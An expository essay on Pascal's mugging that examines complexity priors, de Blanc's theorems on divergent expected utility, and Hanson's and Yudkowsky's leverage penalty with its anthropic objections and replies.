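# Leverage penalties, speed priors and other priors against vast payoffs

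## Pascal's mugging and why a preference for simple hypotheses does not stop it

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. A stranger with no credentials asks for a small sum and promises an enormous benefit in return, or threatens an enormous harm if refused. Hardly anyone would pay, but an agent that multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and takes the action with the highest total seems bound to, because the stranger can always name a number large enough to outweigh the implausibility of the story. The name recalls Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a slim chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes belief in God worth the sacrifices it requires, though the mugging involves only finite quantities.

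One kind of answer to Pascal's mugging limits how much any outcome can be worth. Another changes the probabilities instead, making a hypothesis less credible the more beings it lets the agent affect. The best-known version of this second kind is the leverage penalty, which grew out of a suggestion by the economist Robin Hanson. The case for this odd rule begins with the failure of a more familiar one, which gives simple hypotheses more credence than complicated ones.

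### Expected value, priors and bits

The expected value of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a health ministry can fund a programme that will certainly save 3 lives, or one that has a 1 in 100 chance of saving 1,000 and otherwise saves nobody. The second has an expected value of 1,000 × 1/100 = 10 lives, so an agent that maximises expected value picks it. The rule has no lower limit on probability, so a one-in-a-billion chance of saving ten billion people also counts as 10 lives. It also has no upper limit on value if the agent's utility is unbounded, meaning that its measure of value can rise for ever, for instance in proportion to the number of lives saved.

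A prior is the probability an agent gives a hypothesis before considering some piece of evidence. If a jar holds 1,024 coins, one of which has heads on both sides, and someone draws a coin at random, the prior that it is the two-headed one is 1/1,024, or odds of 1 to 1,023.

Now the coin lands heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin does so half the time, so this evidence is twice as probable if the coin is two-headed. The agent multiplies its odds by this factor, called the likelihood ratio. A likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 is one bit of evidence. Ten heads in a row provide 10 bits, a factor of 2^10 = 1,024, and bring the odds to 1,024 to 1,023, which is almost even. Ten more would bring them to about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the two-headed coin.

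A low prior alone does not rule out justified belief, because evidence strong enough to overcome million-to-one odds is easy to get. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, points out that anyone who tosses a fair coin 20 times and writes down the sequence ends up believing, with good reason, something that had a prior of 1 in 1,048,576.

The jar supplies a prior, but hypotheses about the whole world need one from elsewhere. The most common formal choice goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work of 1964. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that generates the agent's observations, and gives it a weight of about 2^-K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the same output (its Kolmogorov complexity). This weight is called the complexity penalty. A 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million and needs 20 bits of evidence to reach even odds. Some penalty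 of this kind is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many programs and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The penalty depends on length in code, which can differ greatly from length in English. "Thor did it" is a short explanation of lightning in English, but a program that simulates Thor's mind would be far longer than one that simulates Maxwell's equations.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, combines this prior with expected-value maximisation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as giving exponentially more weight to simpler environments and maximising expected reward averaged over all computable ones. No machine can compute AIXI, but it is a useful idealisation here because the mugging concerns what ideal reasoning would recommend.

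### The stranger's offer

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence, invented the case in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people, a number far larger than any in physics. Yudkowsky grants that the story is more complex than it sounds, since our world would have to be a simulation, its host would have to be able to run arbitrarily large programs, and the stranger would have to be in contact with someone on the outside. These conditions add bits to the hypothesis, which lowers its prior probability. But even if that probability were a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would still give, for all practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

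Paying the stranger might instead get the people killed, but because the values are finite, this possibility cancels the chance of saving them only if the two chances are exactly equal. If the chance that paying saves the 3^^^^3 people exceeds the chance that it dooms them by any margin that one could write down, that margin times 3^^^^3 settles the decision. A similar objection works against Pascal's wager, where for every god who rewards belief one can imagine another who punishes it, and the infinite values on each side are easy to set against each other. One commenter on the post compared the threat to the possibility that typing a row of letters on a keyboard sets off a remote catastrophe, which nobody worries about. Another answered that the stranger has at least said what he will do, and that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Others doubted this of a mugger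 with every incentive to lie. The doubt is fair, but it restores the balance only if his words are perfectly uninformative, and it is hard to see why they should be.

Yudkowsky was thinking about how a machine would respond to the mugger. A person would laugh and walk on, but a program that computes complexities and probabilities as specified would not have that reflex unless its designers had built it in. Yudkowsky did not know how to state the reflex as a principle, and he left the problem open.

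Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a three-page dialogue in the journal *Analysis*, brought the case into academic philosophy. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet, which holds 10 livres, the mugger will return the next day with ten times as much. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep his promise at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times as much. Pascal reasonably declines, because a stranger is much less likely to turn up with 20,000 livres than with 100.

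So the mugger offers happy days instead of money. He says he is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension and can grant any finite number of them. He asks Pascal how probable it is that he has such powers and will use them to honour any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so he would break even on an offer of 10 quadrillion days. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, for an expected gain of 100 days minus the one Pascal gives up. Pascal wonders whether he is confused about infinity, but the mugger assures him that his powers are strictly finite, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

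The outcome of the dialogue depends on the order of the questions. When the mugger offered livres, Pascal lowered his probability as the promised sum grew. When the mugger offered happy days of life, Pascal committed himself to one probability for every possible promise before hearing the offer, so the mugger only had to name a large enough number. If Pascal's probability had kept falling at least in proportion to the promise, no offer would have been large enough to tempt him. But he would have needed a reason for lowering it that fast beyond not wanting to be robbed.

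### How large the number has to be

A complexity penalty seems like the right kind of reason, and it is enough against Bostrom's mugger. His offered payoff is a thousand quadrillion, or 10^18, and a 60-bit hypothesis already has a prior of about 1 in 10^18. *Pascal's Muggle* criticizes the dialogue on these grounds, since Yudkowsky would happily give a random person less than one chance in 10^18 of being a "Matrix Lord", which would settle the matter.

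If the stranger raises the offer to a googol lives (10^100), a program of 332 bits, which has a prior of 2^-332 or about 10^-100, gives an expected gain of about one life. A program for the full story, including the laws of the higher universe and the stranger's state of mind, must take more than 332 bits. At 432 bits, the expected gain is about 10^-30 of a life, which is too little to justify paying the five dollars.

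Next the stranger offers a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol. To offset that, the hypothesis would have to be about 3.3 × 10^100 bits long, far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80). The promised payoff has grown by a factor too large to write out, but the hypothesis is only a handful of bits longer than before, because only the number has changed and "10 to the power of 10 to the power of 100" is a short instruction.

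Yudkowsky's rule of thumb is that a number has to involve at least two exponentiations to outweigh the complexity penalty. The rule is loose because the threshold depends on how complicated the rest of the story is. If the story takes 1,000 bits, its prior is around 10^-301, and an offer of 10^400 lives already outweighs that, even with the dozen or so extra bits needed to specify the 400. Ordinary large numbers, such as the number of atoms in the visible universe, fall well below the threshold. For that reason, and because high stakes do not imply a low probability, Yudkowsky objects to people who apply the term "Pascal's mugging" to any charitable appeal with high stakes.

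Payoffs above the crossing point have no upper limit. Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation shows how short descriptions can specify enormous numbers. One arrow is exponentiation, so 3↑3 = 27. Two arrows repeat exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. The number in the 2007 threat, 3^^^^3, has four arrows. A few lines of nested loops can compute any of these numbers, and each further arrow adds only a few bits to the program. So a program of K bits can specify a number far larger than 2^K, while its prior shrinks only to about 2^-K.

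### Why the sum diverges without a mugger

*Pascal's Muggle* argues that the problem extends beyond dealings with strangers, so an agent could not solve it by never paying them. Yudkowsky regrets that his first post did not make this clear.

When an agent uses the 2^-K prior only to predict, all is well. To find the probability of rain it takes the probability of rain under each hypothesis, weights it by the credibility of that hypothesis and adds up the results. No probability exceeds 1, so no hypothesis can contribute more than its own weight, and the sum settles. Expected utility puts a utility in the place of that probability, and nothing holds an unbounded utility below 1. A short argument in *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, an unfinished note, shows what happens then:

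1. Take a program that contains a complete record of everything the agent has observed so far and simply plays it back. It fits the evidence perfectly, however contrived it is.
2. After the playback, let the program compute a large number f(m) from some chosen whole number m, and then simulate f(m) long and happy lives.
3. The program's length is a huge constant C, for the record and the machinery, plus about log m bits to specify m (logarithms to base 2). Its prior is therefore about 2^-C divided by m.
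4. If value rises in proportion to happy lives, this hypothesis adds 2^-C × f(m)/m to the expected utility.
5. There is one such program for every m, and the agent has to add them all.

Even if f(m) is only 2^m, the ratio f(m)/m is about 102 at m = 10, about 52,000 at m = 20 and about 10^28 at m = 100. However large C is, the terms eventually pass 1 and keep growing, so the sum diverges, meaning it never settles on a finite number. The note uses f(m) = m↑↑↑m, for which the terms pass 1 sooner.

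In this argument, the agent faces no threat and is only deciding whether to make tea, yet both options have infinite expected utility.

The St Petersburg gamble is an older puzzle with the same structure. A coin is tossed until it lands tails, and the prize doubles with each toss. The gambler has a half chance of winning 2, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8 and so on, and each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) notes that standard theory assigns this same infinite value to a one-half chance of the gamble and to a version with every prize doubled, even though the doubled version is clearly the best of the three. Many theorists conclude that unbounded utilities are irrational. Others keep unbounded utilities but give up numerical expected values and rank such gambles by new rules. The paper instead uses infinite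 numbers that can differ in size, so that a probability p of the gamble is worth p times as much as the gamble. This restores a ranking but does not stop the mugging, because an infinite prize in this system, multiplied by any ordinary positive probability, is still infinite and outweighs every finite good.

### De Blanc's two theorems

The argument with the happy lives relies on one prior and one view of value. Peter de Blanc, a mathematician then at Temple University, proved a more general result in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). He had discussed a variant of the problem with Yudkowsky the year before.

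In his model, the environment is an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent has seen the outputs for finitely many inputs and wants to know how good the output would be for an untried input k. He makes three assumptions. First, the agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits its data. Second, those probabilities may be uncomputable, but they stay above some positive computable function of the programs' index numbers. Third, the absolute value of the utility of outputs is at least as large as some computable function that has no upper limit. The expected utility of trying k then does not converge. Because a bounded utility always gives a convergent sum, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

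The proof uses the theory of "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that print the largest number before halting. Let B(x) be the largest output on input k among the programs numbered up to x that halt on that input. B grows so fast that it exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each of these record-setting programs, de Blanc builds a hypothesis that reproduces all the known data and, on any new input, returns an output whose utility is at least as large as the record. Because the floor on probabilities is computable, there is a computable limit on how fast the probabilities of these hypotheses can shrink, and B outpaces that limit infinitely often. Infinitely many terms of the sum therefore have an absolute value of at least 1, so the sum cannot converge.

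Making the complexity penalty harsher does not help. Even if an agent gave the n-th program a weight proportional to 2^(-2^n), the theorem would still apply, because the weights would still have a computable floor. A prior can escape the theorem only by giving some computable hypotheses a probability of zero or by letting the probability depend on how large a payoff the program actually produces. The leverage penalty does the second.

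*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts over time. In each cycle the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a perception, which may depend on all the actions so far. The agent again gives every computable environment a positive probability, with a computable lower bound. If its utility function has no upper bound, again in a way that a computation can exhibit, the expected utility of any policy is either undefined or plus infinity. If the function has no lower bound, the expected utility is either undefined or minus infinity. If it has neither bound, the expected utility is undefined. The theorem holds after any finite history, so learning does not solve the problem. Observations rule out some of the environments that cause it, but infinitely many others fit whatever the agent has seen.

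In the abstract of his 2009 paper, de Blanc concedes "maybe one not-so-plausible assumption". He probably means the assumption that utility depends only on the agent's perceptions, which he later singles out as perhaps the most philosophically questionable. This is like supposing that people care about their impressions of their families and not about the families. If utility depends on the world itself, his proof no longer applies, and whether the sum converges depends on the utility function. The argument with the simulated lives was an attempt to avoid this assumption by counting lives whether or not the agent perceives them. It relies on other assumptions instead, including a distinction between a program's workspace and the part of its computation that counts as real, and its more general version has gaps. It makes divergence look likely for utility functions that depend on the world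 itself, but does not prove it for all of them.

Large payoffs make choice difficult when they are supposed to depend on what the agent does. The environments in the 2009 proof deliver their enormous utilities whatever the agent does, so they drop out if two policies are compared by adding up only the differences between them. But it takes only a few extra bits to describe an environment that pays out only if the agent's next action is a particular one, and with such environments included, the differences also grow without limit.

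De Blanc lists four ways to avoid the problem. The agent's utility could depend on more than its perceptions, or its utility function could be uncomputable. His example of an uncomputable function sets the utility of a sequence of perceptions equal to its Kolmogorov complexity, so no short program can produce a very valuable sequence. He states that expected utility is then finite even though the function is unbounded, but the function is not a plausible account of what anyone values. The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses, leaving out some computable environments. Finally, it could have a bounded utility function, which he calls perhaps the simplest approach.

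Later formal work on universal agents has mostly kept utility bounded. AIXI in its usual form does this by taking rewards from a limited range and discounting later ones so that the total is finite. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the reward sum with a much wider class of utility functions over whole histories, while keeping the 2^-K weights. They show that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means roughly that a long enough opening stretch of a history fixes its utility as closely as one likes. To show why continuity is needed, they describe an agent whose only reward comes the first time it takes a certain action, and equals 1 − 1/t if it does so at step t. Waiting one more step is always better but waiting forever earns nothing, so there is no best policy.

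The histories in Wyeth and Hutter's model are sequences over a finite alphabet, which form a compact space, and every continuous real-valued function on a compact space is bounded. Continuity, the condition that guarantees a best policy, therefore also excludes the stranger's limitless promises. The paper also explores a pessimistic rule, which for bounded utilities takes the lowest expected value among all the probability distributions compatible with the agent's incomplete beliefs. This kind of pessimism gives no general protection either, since the result can still be infinite for an unbounded non-negative utility. Wyeth and Hutter leave larger classes of utility function to future work, and Wyeth's short note on the paper, *AIXI with general utility functions*, describes it as an early conference version without complete proofs. De Blanc's dilemma therefore remains, and an agent that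 takes every computable world seriously and sets no limit on value needs a prior that responds to the size of the payoff.

### Two tests for a prior

Such a prior has to do two things, and they pull against each other.

Let P(N) be the agent's probability that paying the mugger will save N lives. The expected number of lives saved is then N × P(N). Promising a larger number stops helping the mugger only if this product stays below some ceiling, which requires P(N) to fall at least as fast as 1/N. The complexity penalty does not make P(N) fall that fast, because it grows by only a few bits when the promise goes from a googol lives to a googolplex.

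One test of a prior is whether good evidence can still convince the agent that the stakes are large. To reach even odds, the agent needs about log₂(1/P(N)) bits of evidence. The complexity penalty does well on this test, because a story of 1,000 bits takes about 1,000 bits of evidence to establish, almost regardless of how many lives are in it. With a prior of 1/N, a googol lives would take only 332 bits, but a googolplex would take 3.3 × 10^100. *Pascal's Muggle* opens with an agent in that position. The agent has put the chance of saving a googolplex lives below one in a googolplex, so even when the shabby stranger snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette of him appears in the sky, it has to go on believing that the offer is bogus.

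## Hanson's argument that few people can decide the fate of many

A prior that falls as fast as 1/N defeats the mugger, but an agent that adopts it only to keep its five dollars is rationalising. Robin Hanson offered an independent reason for it in 2007, in a two-sentence comment under Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*. Other commenters had suggested that worlds in which vast numbers of people come to harm are improbable in themselves. One of them argued that the chance of 3^^^^3 people existing must be about 1 in 3^^^^3. Hanson thought it more promising to assume that harm on this scale has a "low correlation with what any random person claims to be able to effect". An agent that follows him can believe in a world with any number of people while doubting that any particular person's choice determines what happens to them all.

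The difference matters because Yudkowsky had already rejected the simpler idea that events are less probable because they would do more harm. The first nuclear physicists had to work out whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and he asked whether they should have skipped the calculation on the grounds that anything so deadly must be improbable. Physics does not make events rarer because they are worse, and it lets small causes have huge effects, as the first replicating molecule on the ancient Earth did. Under Hanson's proposal, the number of people at risk does not affect whether nitrogen burns. The proposal instead treats it as improbable that someone is one of the few people whose bomb might ignite it, but a physicist at Los Alamos had ample evidence of being one of them.

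At first Yudkowsky took Hanson's comment for an arbitrary penalty on people getting hurt. It made sense to him only when another commenter, Michael Vassar, paraphrased it and called it "fairly trivially provable". Hanson had written about what a random person claims to be able to effect, while Vassar wrote about what one random person can effect. Hanson's version therefore depends on how often people who make such claims are right, which is partly a matter of psychology, whereas Vassar's depends only on how many people can hold such power, which can be settled by counting. Yudkowsky then argued that 3^^^^3 people cannot all have sole control over one another's existence, so the probability that any one person's yes-or-no decision controls all of them has to shrink in proportion to their number. He thought this addressed the root of the problem, though he called it a starting point and not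 a full formal answer.

### Counting the deciders

Suppose one person in a world of a million controls a switch that determines whether everyone lives or dies. Someone who knows this, but not which of the million people they are, has a one-in-a-million chance of controlling the switch. The expected number of lives that depend on them is therefore 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1. The result is the same for a billion people or a googolplex, because the chance of controlling the switch shrinks by the same factor as the number of lives grows.

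Spreading the power among more people doesn't change the expected number of lives a random person controls either. If a thousand people each control a switch for a thousand others, a random person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of controlling 1,000 lives. If everyone has a switch only for themselves, each person controls one life. The expected number is 1 in both cases because each life depends on exactly one person, so adding up the lives each person controls counts every life once.

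Real outcomes usually depend on several people, and *Pascal's Muggle* makes room for this with two loose definitions. A person is "solely responsible" for an outcome if the causal chain leading to it runs through no more than ten people's decisions, so at most ten people can be solely responsible for any one event. An outcome is someone's "fate" if it is so decisive that only about ten decisions of similar size could settle how well that person's life goes, to within 50 percent. Anyone's fate can therefore be decided on at most ten occasions. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent picked at random from all the agents in reality has at most a 100/X chance of being solely responsible for the fate of X people. He does not write out the steps in between, but they are short:

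1. Let N be the number of people in the world, and let D be the number of them who are each solely responsible for the fate of at least X people.
2. List every pair made up of a decider and a person whose fate that decider settles. Each decider appears with at least X people, so the list has at least D × X entries.
3. Nobody's fate is settled on more than 10 occasions, with more than 10 deciders on each, so nobody appears on the receiving end more than 100 times. The list has at most 100 × N entries.
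4. Therefore D × X is at most 100 × N, and the deciders' share of the population, D/N, is at most 100/X.

The bound does not depend on the size of the population, so it holds in any finite world. The two tens are placeholders. Allowing 50 deciders and 20 occasions would raise the bound to 1,000/X, which does not help a mugger who needs it to be much larger than 1/X. If the agent assigns a probability of one in a billion to a world of the kind the mugger describes, the expected number of lives in it that depend on the agent is at most 100 × 10^-9, or one ten-millionth. Naming a larger X does not change this figure. The bound covers only one promise at a time, however, so Yudkowsky adds a complexity penalty to keep the sum over infinitely many promises finite.

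### From a count to a prior

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it shows only that few people hold such power, not that this agent isn't one of them. To turn the count into a prior, the agent has to reason as if it could have been anyone, so Yudkowsky applies the bound "at the dawn of reasoning", before the agent has looked to see who it is. The result depends on which assumption the agent then uses. The self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which an agent reasons as if drawn at random from the observers in the actual world, yields the penalty. The rival self-indication assumption (SIA) also favours worlds in proportion to how many observers they contain, which cancels the penalty's factor of N.

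A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* challenged this step by imagining that the mugger promises to tell each of his 3^^^^3 victims that they are powerless. The person he is talking to has received no such message, and so can be sure of not being a victim. If the mugger is honest, this person must be the one who decides.

Yudkowsky had anticipated the move, and replied that in any world where somebody has this power and uses it, nearly all minds are at the leaves of the tree rather than the root. A smaller case shows why the messages do not help the mugger. In a world with one decider and a million informed victims, a randomly chosen person has about a one-in-a-million chance of not having received the message. In an ordinary world, nobody receives it. Not having received a message is therefore about a million times more probable in the ordinary world, which counts against the mugger's story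 by the same factor he was trying to remove.

The commenter mainly objected that Solomonoff's method does not reason like this, and he was right about that, because the method considers only program length. Picking out an arbitrary individual among N takes about log₂ N bits, which gives a penalty of 1/N, so the leverage penalty ordinarily seems to be just the penalty for locating oneself in the world. But "the person who holds the switch" is a short description however large N is. A complexity penalty counts only those few bits for the decider, whereas Hanson's argument applies the full log₂ N bits to everyone, however easy they are to describe.

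According to the same thread, anyone who amends Solomonoff's method in this way must also accept the Doomsday Argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter devised. If humanity were going to number many trillions, only a tiny fraction of all humans would live as early in history as we do, so our early position is evidence that not many people will come after us. Many philosophers think this inference is mistaken, and those who do need to explain why the same kind of inference is sound when a mugger is involved.

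### Pigs and paperclips

The third step of the count assumes that the beings whose fate is at stake belong to the population from which the agent is drawn. One commenter got around this assumption by having the mugger threaten to build a factory farm for 3^^^^^3 pigs rather than harm humans. If the agent cares about pigs but does not think it could have been one, the pigs add to the stakes without adding to N. In a world with ten people, one switch and any number of pigs, each person has a one in ten chance of controlling the switch, so the penalty almost disappears.

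Another participant pointed out that the answer fails unless ethics and anthropics use the same measure. Anthropics is the study of how to reason from the fact that one is a particular observer. The agent has to count the beings it might have been the same way it counts the beings it cares about. This is fairly easy to fix for pigs, because they have experiences and an agent can treat itself as a random draw from everything that has experiences.

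Paperclips are a harder case for Hanson's argument. Discussions of artificial intelligence often use the example of a machine whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in existence. A mugger can offer it 3↑↑↑3 of them. Nobody could have been a paperclip, so the argument doesn't protect this machine from the mugger, even with a very broad definition of an observer, although its predicament looks the same as that of a person who is offered lives.

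Yudkowsky's second version of the argument, in *Pascal's Muggle*, replaces people with nodes in a causal graph. Such a graph represents a world as a set of nodes, with an arrow from one node to another wherever the first influences the second. He argues that a randomly selected node in a finite graph should have at most a 100/3↑↑↑3 chance of occupying a unique position with respect to 3↑↑↑3 other nodes. The derivation is the same as for people, with controlling nodes in place of deciders and controlled nodes in place of the people who depend on them. Since 3↑↑↑3 paperclips take up at least 3↑↑↑3 nodes, the full penalty applies to the machine.

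The machine cannot avoid the penalty by arguing that it thinks and so is not a paperclip. Ruling out every node that cannot think does leave it as one of a few, one of which holds the switch. But the fact that it thinks is also evidence about which world it is in. In a world where paperclips outnumber thinkers by 3↑↑↑3 to a handful, a random node almost never thinks, so the fact that the machine does counts against its being in such a world by roughly the same factor as the penalty.

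This saves the penalty but extends it far beyond muggers. If being a thinking node is evidence against worlds where thinking nodes are rare, it is also evidence against every large and mostly lifeless universe, even those where nobody has any power over the lifeless matter. Astronomers believe they live in a universe like that. The rule was originally a reason to doubt one's own importance, and Hanson's remark about people doesn't support extending it to how much empty space and rock there is.

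The machine could instead value its share of all the paperclips that could exist. That share can never exceed 1, so the mugger's offer is no longer persuasive. But this is a bounded utility function, so it solves the problem by changing the machine's goal, which makes the penalty unnecessary.

### A single intense experience

The mugger can also promise a vast payoff that doesn't involve a large number of people or things. He might offer one person a single moment of pleasure 3↑↑↑3 times as intense as an ordinary good experience. This affects only one person, so X is 1 and the count imposes no penalty. A related suggestion under *Pascal's Mugging* was a giant mind whose death would matter as much as the deaths of 3^^^^3 human beings.

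The commenter who raised the giant mind also suggested, as an answer, that one should then expect to be a figment inside it. A more general reply again relies on nodes. A brain like ours can presumably feel only so much, so a pleasure 3↑↑↑3 times as intense would need an enormously larger brain or enormously more computation, and all of that machinery consists of nodes. If each node can carry at most a fixed value v, then X nodes carry at most v × X. An agent with a 100/X chance of controlling them has an expected value of at most 100 × v at stake, just as with separate lives.

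This is a good reply if intensity of feeling depends on physical resources. However, the counting argument does not establish the cap on value per node, which is a further assumption about ethics and psychology. Decision theory allows an agent to care to any degree about one small event. Several people in the 2007 discussion preferred to restate the threat as a threat to create, by any means, 3^^^^3 units of disutility as measured by the agent's own utility function. If that function can assign such a number to something that occupies a single node, the leverage penalty has no effect.

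The penalty lets total utility grow without limit as the number of lives or places grows, but it still needs a limit on how much utility can be at stake in each one. Valuing lives equally and adding them up meets this condition, but the belief among Pascal's contemporaries that a single soul could suffer infinitely violates it.

### The passer-by

Suppose a woman walking past overhears the mugger's offer to a man. If the penalty applies only to hypotheses that give the agent leverage, she can judge the mugger's story by its complexity, because no lives depend on her, and she may strongly hope that the man pays. If he refuses, she may decide to hand over five dollars of her own. The lives then depend on her, so the penalty applies and her probability that the mugger is honest falls sharply. This cannot be right, because nothing about the mugger has changed.

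The objection works against a penalty that refers to "my own choice", but Hanson's argument depends on how many people hold such power, which is the same whoever counts them. In a world of X people with one decider, hardly anyone is the decider or within earshot of the decider. If five people are in the alley, a random person's chance of being among them is 5/X. The woman should therefore find the story about as incredible as the man does, and stepping forward barely changes her position. This is easier to see in Hanson's original wording than in the later restatements, because the original concerns what a random person claims, and everybody in the alley has heard the same claim.

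The same is true of lotteries. Suppose a stranger tells a woman in a country of fifty million people that she has won the only jackpot, and asks to take away her passport. A neighbour who overhears has as much reason to be suspicious as she does, even though only she stands to gain.

The reply depends on the audience being small. Suppose the mugger broadcasts the scene to all X people whose lives are supposedly at stake. If his story is true, almost everyone is a viewer, so the viewers' own position gives them no reason to doubt it. Thechance that a random person is the man in the alley is one in X if the story is true, and one in ten billion if the broadcast is a hoax with an audience of ten billion. If X is a googol, he should be more sceptical than his viewers by a factor of 10^90, even though they have all heard the same words and could discuss them. The disagreement comes from reasoning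 as if one were a random draw from the people in the world, and it remains even when everyone shares the same evidence.

### Worlds without end

The last step of the count divides by the number of people in the world, which is possible only if that number is finite. If there are infinitely many people, there may also be infinitely many deciders, and infinity divided by infinity has no definite value.

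Besides leaving the fraction undefined, an infinite population allows everyone to control the fates of many people. If the people are numbered from 1 without end, person 1 can control a switch for the first million people, person 2 a switch for the second million, and so on. Everyone's fate then depends on exactly one person, as it did in the world with a single switch. In a finite population, this would mean that at most one person in a million could control a million lives, but an infinite population never runs out of people to be controlled, so everyone can. The same construction works with 3↑↑↑3 in place of a million. A mugger who claims that reality is infinite can therefore accept everything Hanson said about finite populations and still deny that his listener's position is unusual.

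*Pascal's Muggle* suggests in a parenthesis that if problems arise only when infinity comes in, "maybe it's infinity that has the problem". That is too quick, because a program that runs forever and keeps adding to its world can be very short, so an agent that takes every computable world seriously gives infinite ones a substantial probability. Later in the post, Yudkowsky says his approach requires either that only programs with finitely many nodes exist, or that a finite amount of weight can somehow be divided among infinitely many nodes, so that each moment of experience gets a definite share.

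Ruling out infinite worlds by assumption would give zero probability to something that may well be true. Dividing up a finite weight is more attractive, but weighting only the chance of being each person is not enough. Suppose person n has a weight of 1/2^n, so that the weights add up to 1, and an agent's chance of being person n equals that weight. Everyone in the infinite line still controls a million lives, so the expected number of lives the agent controls is still a million.

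The bound holds again if the agent measures the stakes by the same weights it uses for its chance of being each person. Each person has exactly one decider, so the combined weights of the groups that the deciders control also add up to 1. If person n's group weighs r times as much as person n, then the average of r, weighted by the agent's chance of being each person, is exactly 1. The single switch in the finite world gave the same result, with headcount in place of weight. As the example with the pigs showed, the result requires the two sets of weights to match.

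The computer engineer Wei Dai defended a measure of this kind in the discussion under *Pascal's Mugging*, proposing that a person counts for less the more information it takes to specify their universe and locate them within it. Yudkowsky asked whether he could then make his life more valuable by putting a huge, uniquely shaped arrow in orbit pointing at him, so that a very simple program could find him. Dai admitted this was a serious problem, but noted that the arrow would raise the value of everyone nearby by almost the same factor, so it might change fewer decisions than expected. Nick Bostrom commented that a measure based on Turing machines was a natural approach to explore. But he knew of no fully satisfactory way to assign such probabilities over infinitely many observers, and he wanted to see the details before accepting that it would work.

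## Yudkowsky's combined penalty for complexity and leverage

Hanson's count makes each promise safe by itself, but the agent has to add up the expected payoffs for every number a mugger might name. Yudkowsky therefore applied the leverage and complexity penalties together.

### How fast the probability has to fall

In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging*, Pascal loses his wallet because he names a probability before he hears the offer. *Counting on numbers*, by the philosopher Peter Baumann (2009), is a short reply based on this mistake. Baumann describes a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would agree to go first. In a second game, the first player names n, the second names m, and the second wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. This is equivalent to the first game, since the second player only has to name a number higher than n. The mugging is a third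 version, in which 1/n is a probability and m is a utility. Pascal should therefore wait for the offer before he names a probability, and should name a lower one for a larger promise. Baumann adds in a footnote that Pascal had already done this when the mugger was offering livres, and that the mugger did not object.

The forum post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* rejects Baumann's reply because money is a poor model for magic. A stranger needs more wealth to pay 20,000 livres than to pay 100, but a magician who can grant any finite number of happy days may find a quadrillion as easy as ten. Pascal's probability should therefore depend on whether the mugger has such powers, not on how much he promises. If Pascal gives even a 1 in 10^30 chance to an honest magician with unlimited powers, his probability that the mugger will deliver can never fall below that, and some promise will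 be large enough to outweigh it. The objection doesn't apply to Hanson's count, which assumes only that hardly anyone gets to direct the magic, not that the magic runs out.

A probability can also keep falling as the promised payoff grows, but too slowly to stop the expected payoff from growing. Suppose the probability halves each time the number of lives promised grows tenfold. For a googol (10^100) lives, it is then 2^-100, or about 10^-30, but the expected number of lives saved is about 10^70.

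In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, the writer Gwern compares this kind of prior with two others, one under which the probability shrinks as fast as the payoff grows and one under which it shrinks faster. With either of those, an agent that refuses a small promise will also refuse a larger one at the same price. Gwern prefers the first because a mugger can exploit the second by dividing up his offer. Instead of asking for $20, he asks for a penny 2,000 times and promises a 2,000th of the reward each time. If the probability shrinks faster than the payoff grows, each small promise is so much more credible that the agent may accept them all, and lose the $20 it would have refused to hand over all at once. Gwern claims that an agent whose probability shrinks exactly in proportion treats the divided and undivided offers alike.

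The arithmetic does not support this. Suppose that every prior assigns a probability of one in a million to a promise to save 1,000 lives, and that the mugger either makes this promise 2,000 times, for a penny each time, or promises to save 2 million lives for $20.

| How the probability depends on the number of lives N | Expected lives saved, one $20 offer | Expected lives saved, 2,000 penny offers |
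|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2 | 2 |
| Falls as 1/√N | 0.045 | 2 |
| Falls as 1/N | 0.001 | 2 |
| Falls as 1/N² | 0.0000005 | 2 |

Only the prior that ignores the size of the promise gives the same result both ways, and under that prior Pascal hands over his wallet. Under the proportional prior, every offer has the same expected value, so 2,000 offers are worth 2,000 times as much as one.

Gwern's claim would be true if the probability depended on the ratio between the reward and the price. He seems to have something like this in mind, since he describes an agent that rejects every mugging if a certain constant is 0.9 and accepts every mugging if it is 1.1. But a mugger would then become less credible by asking for less money for the same reward, which Hanson's count doesn't support.

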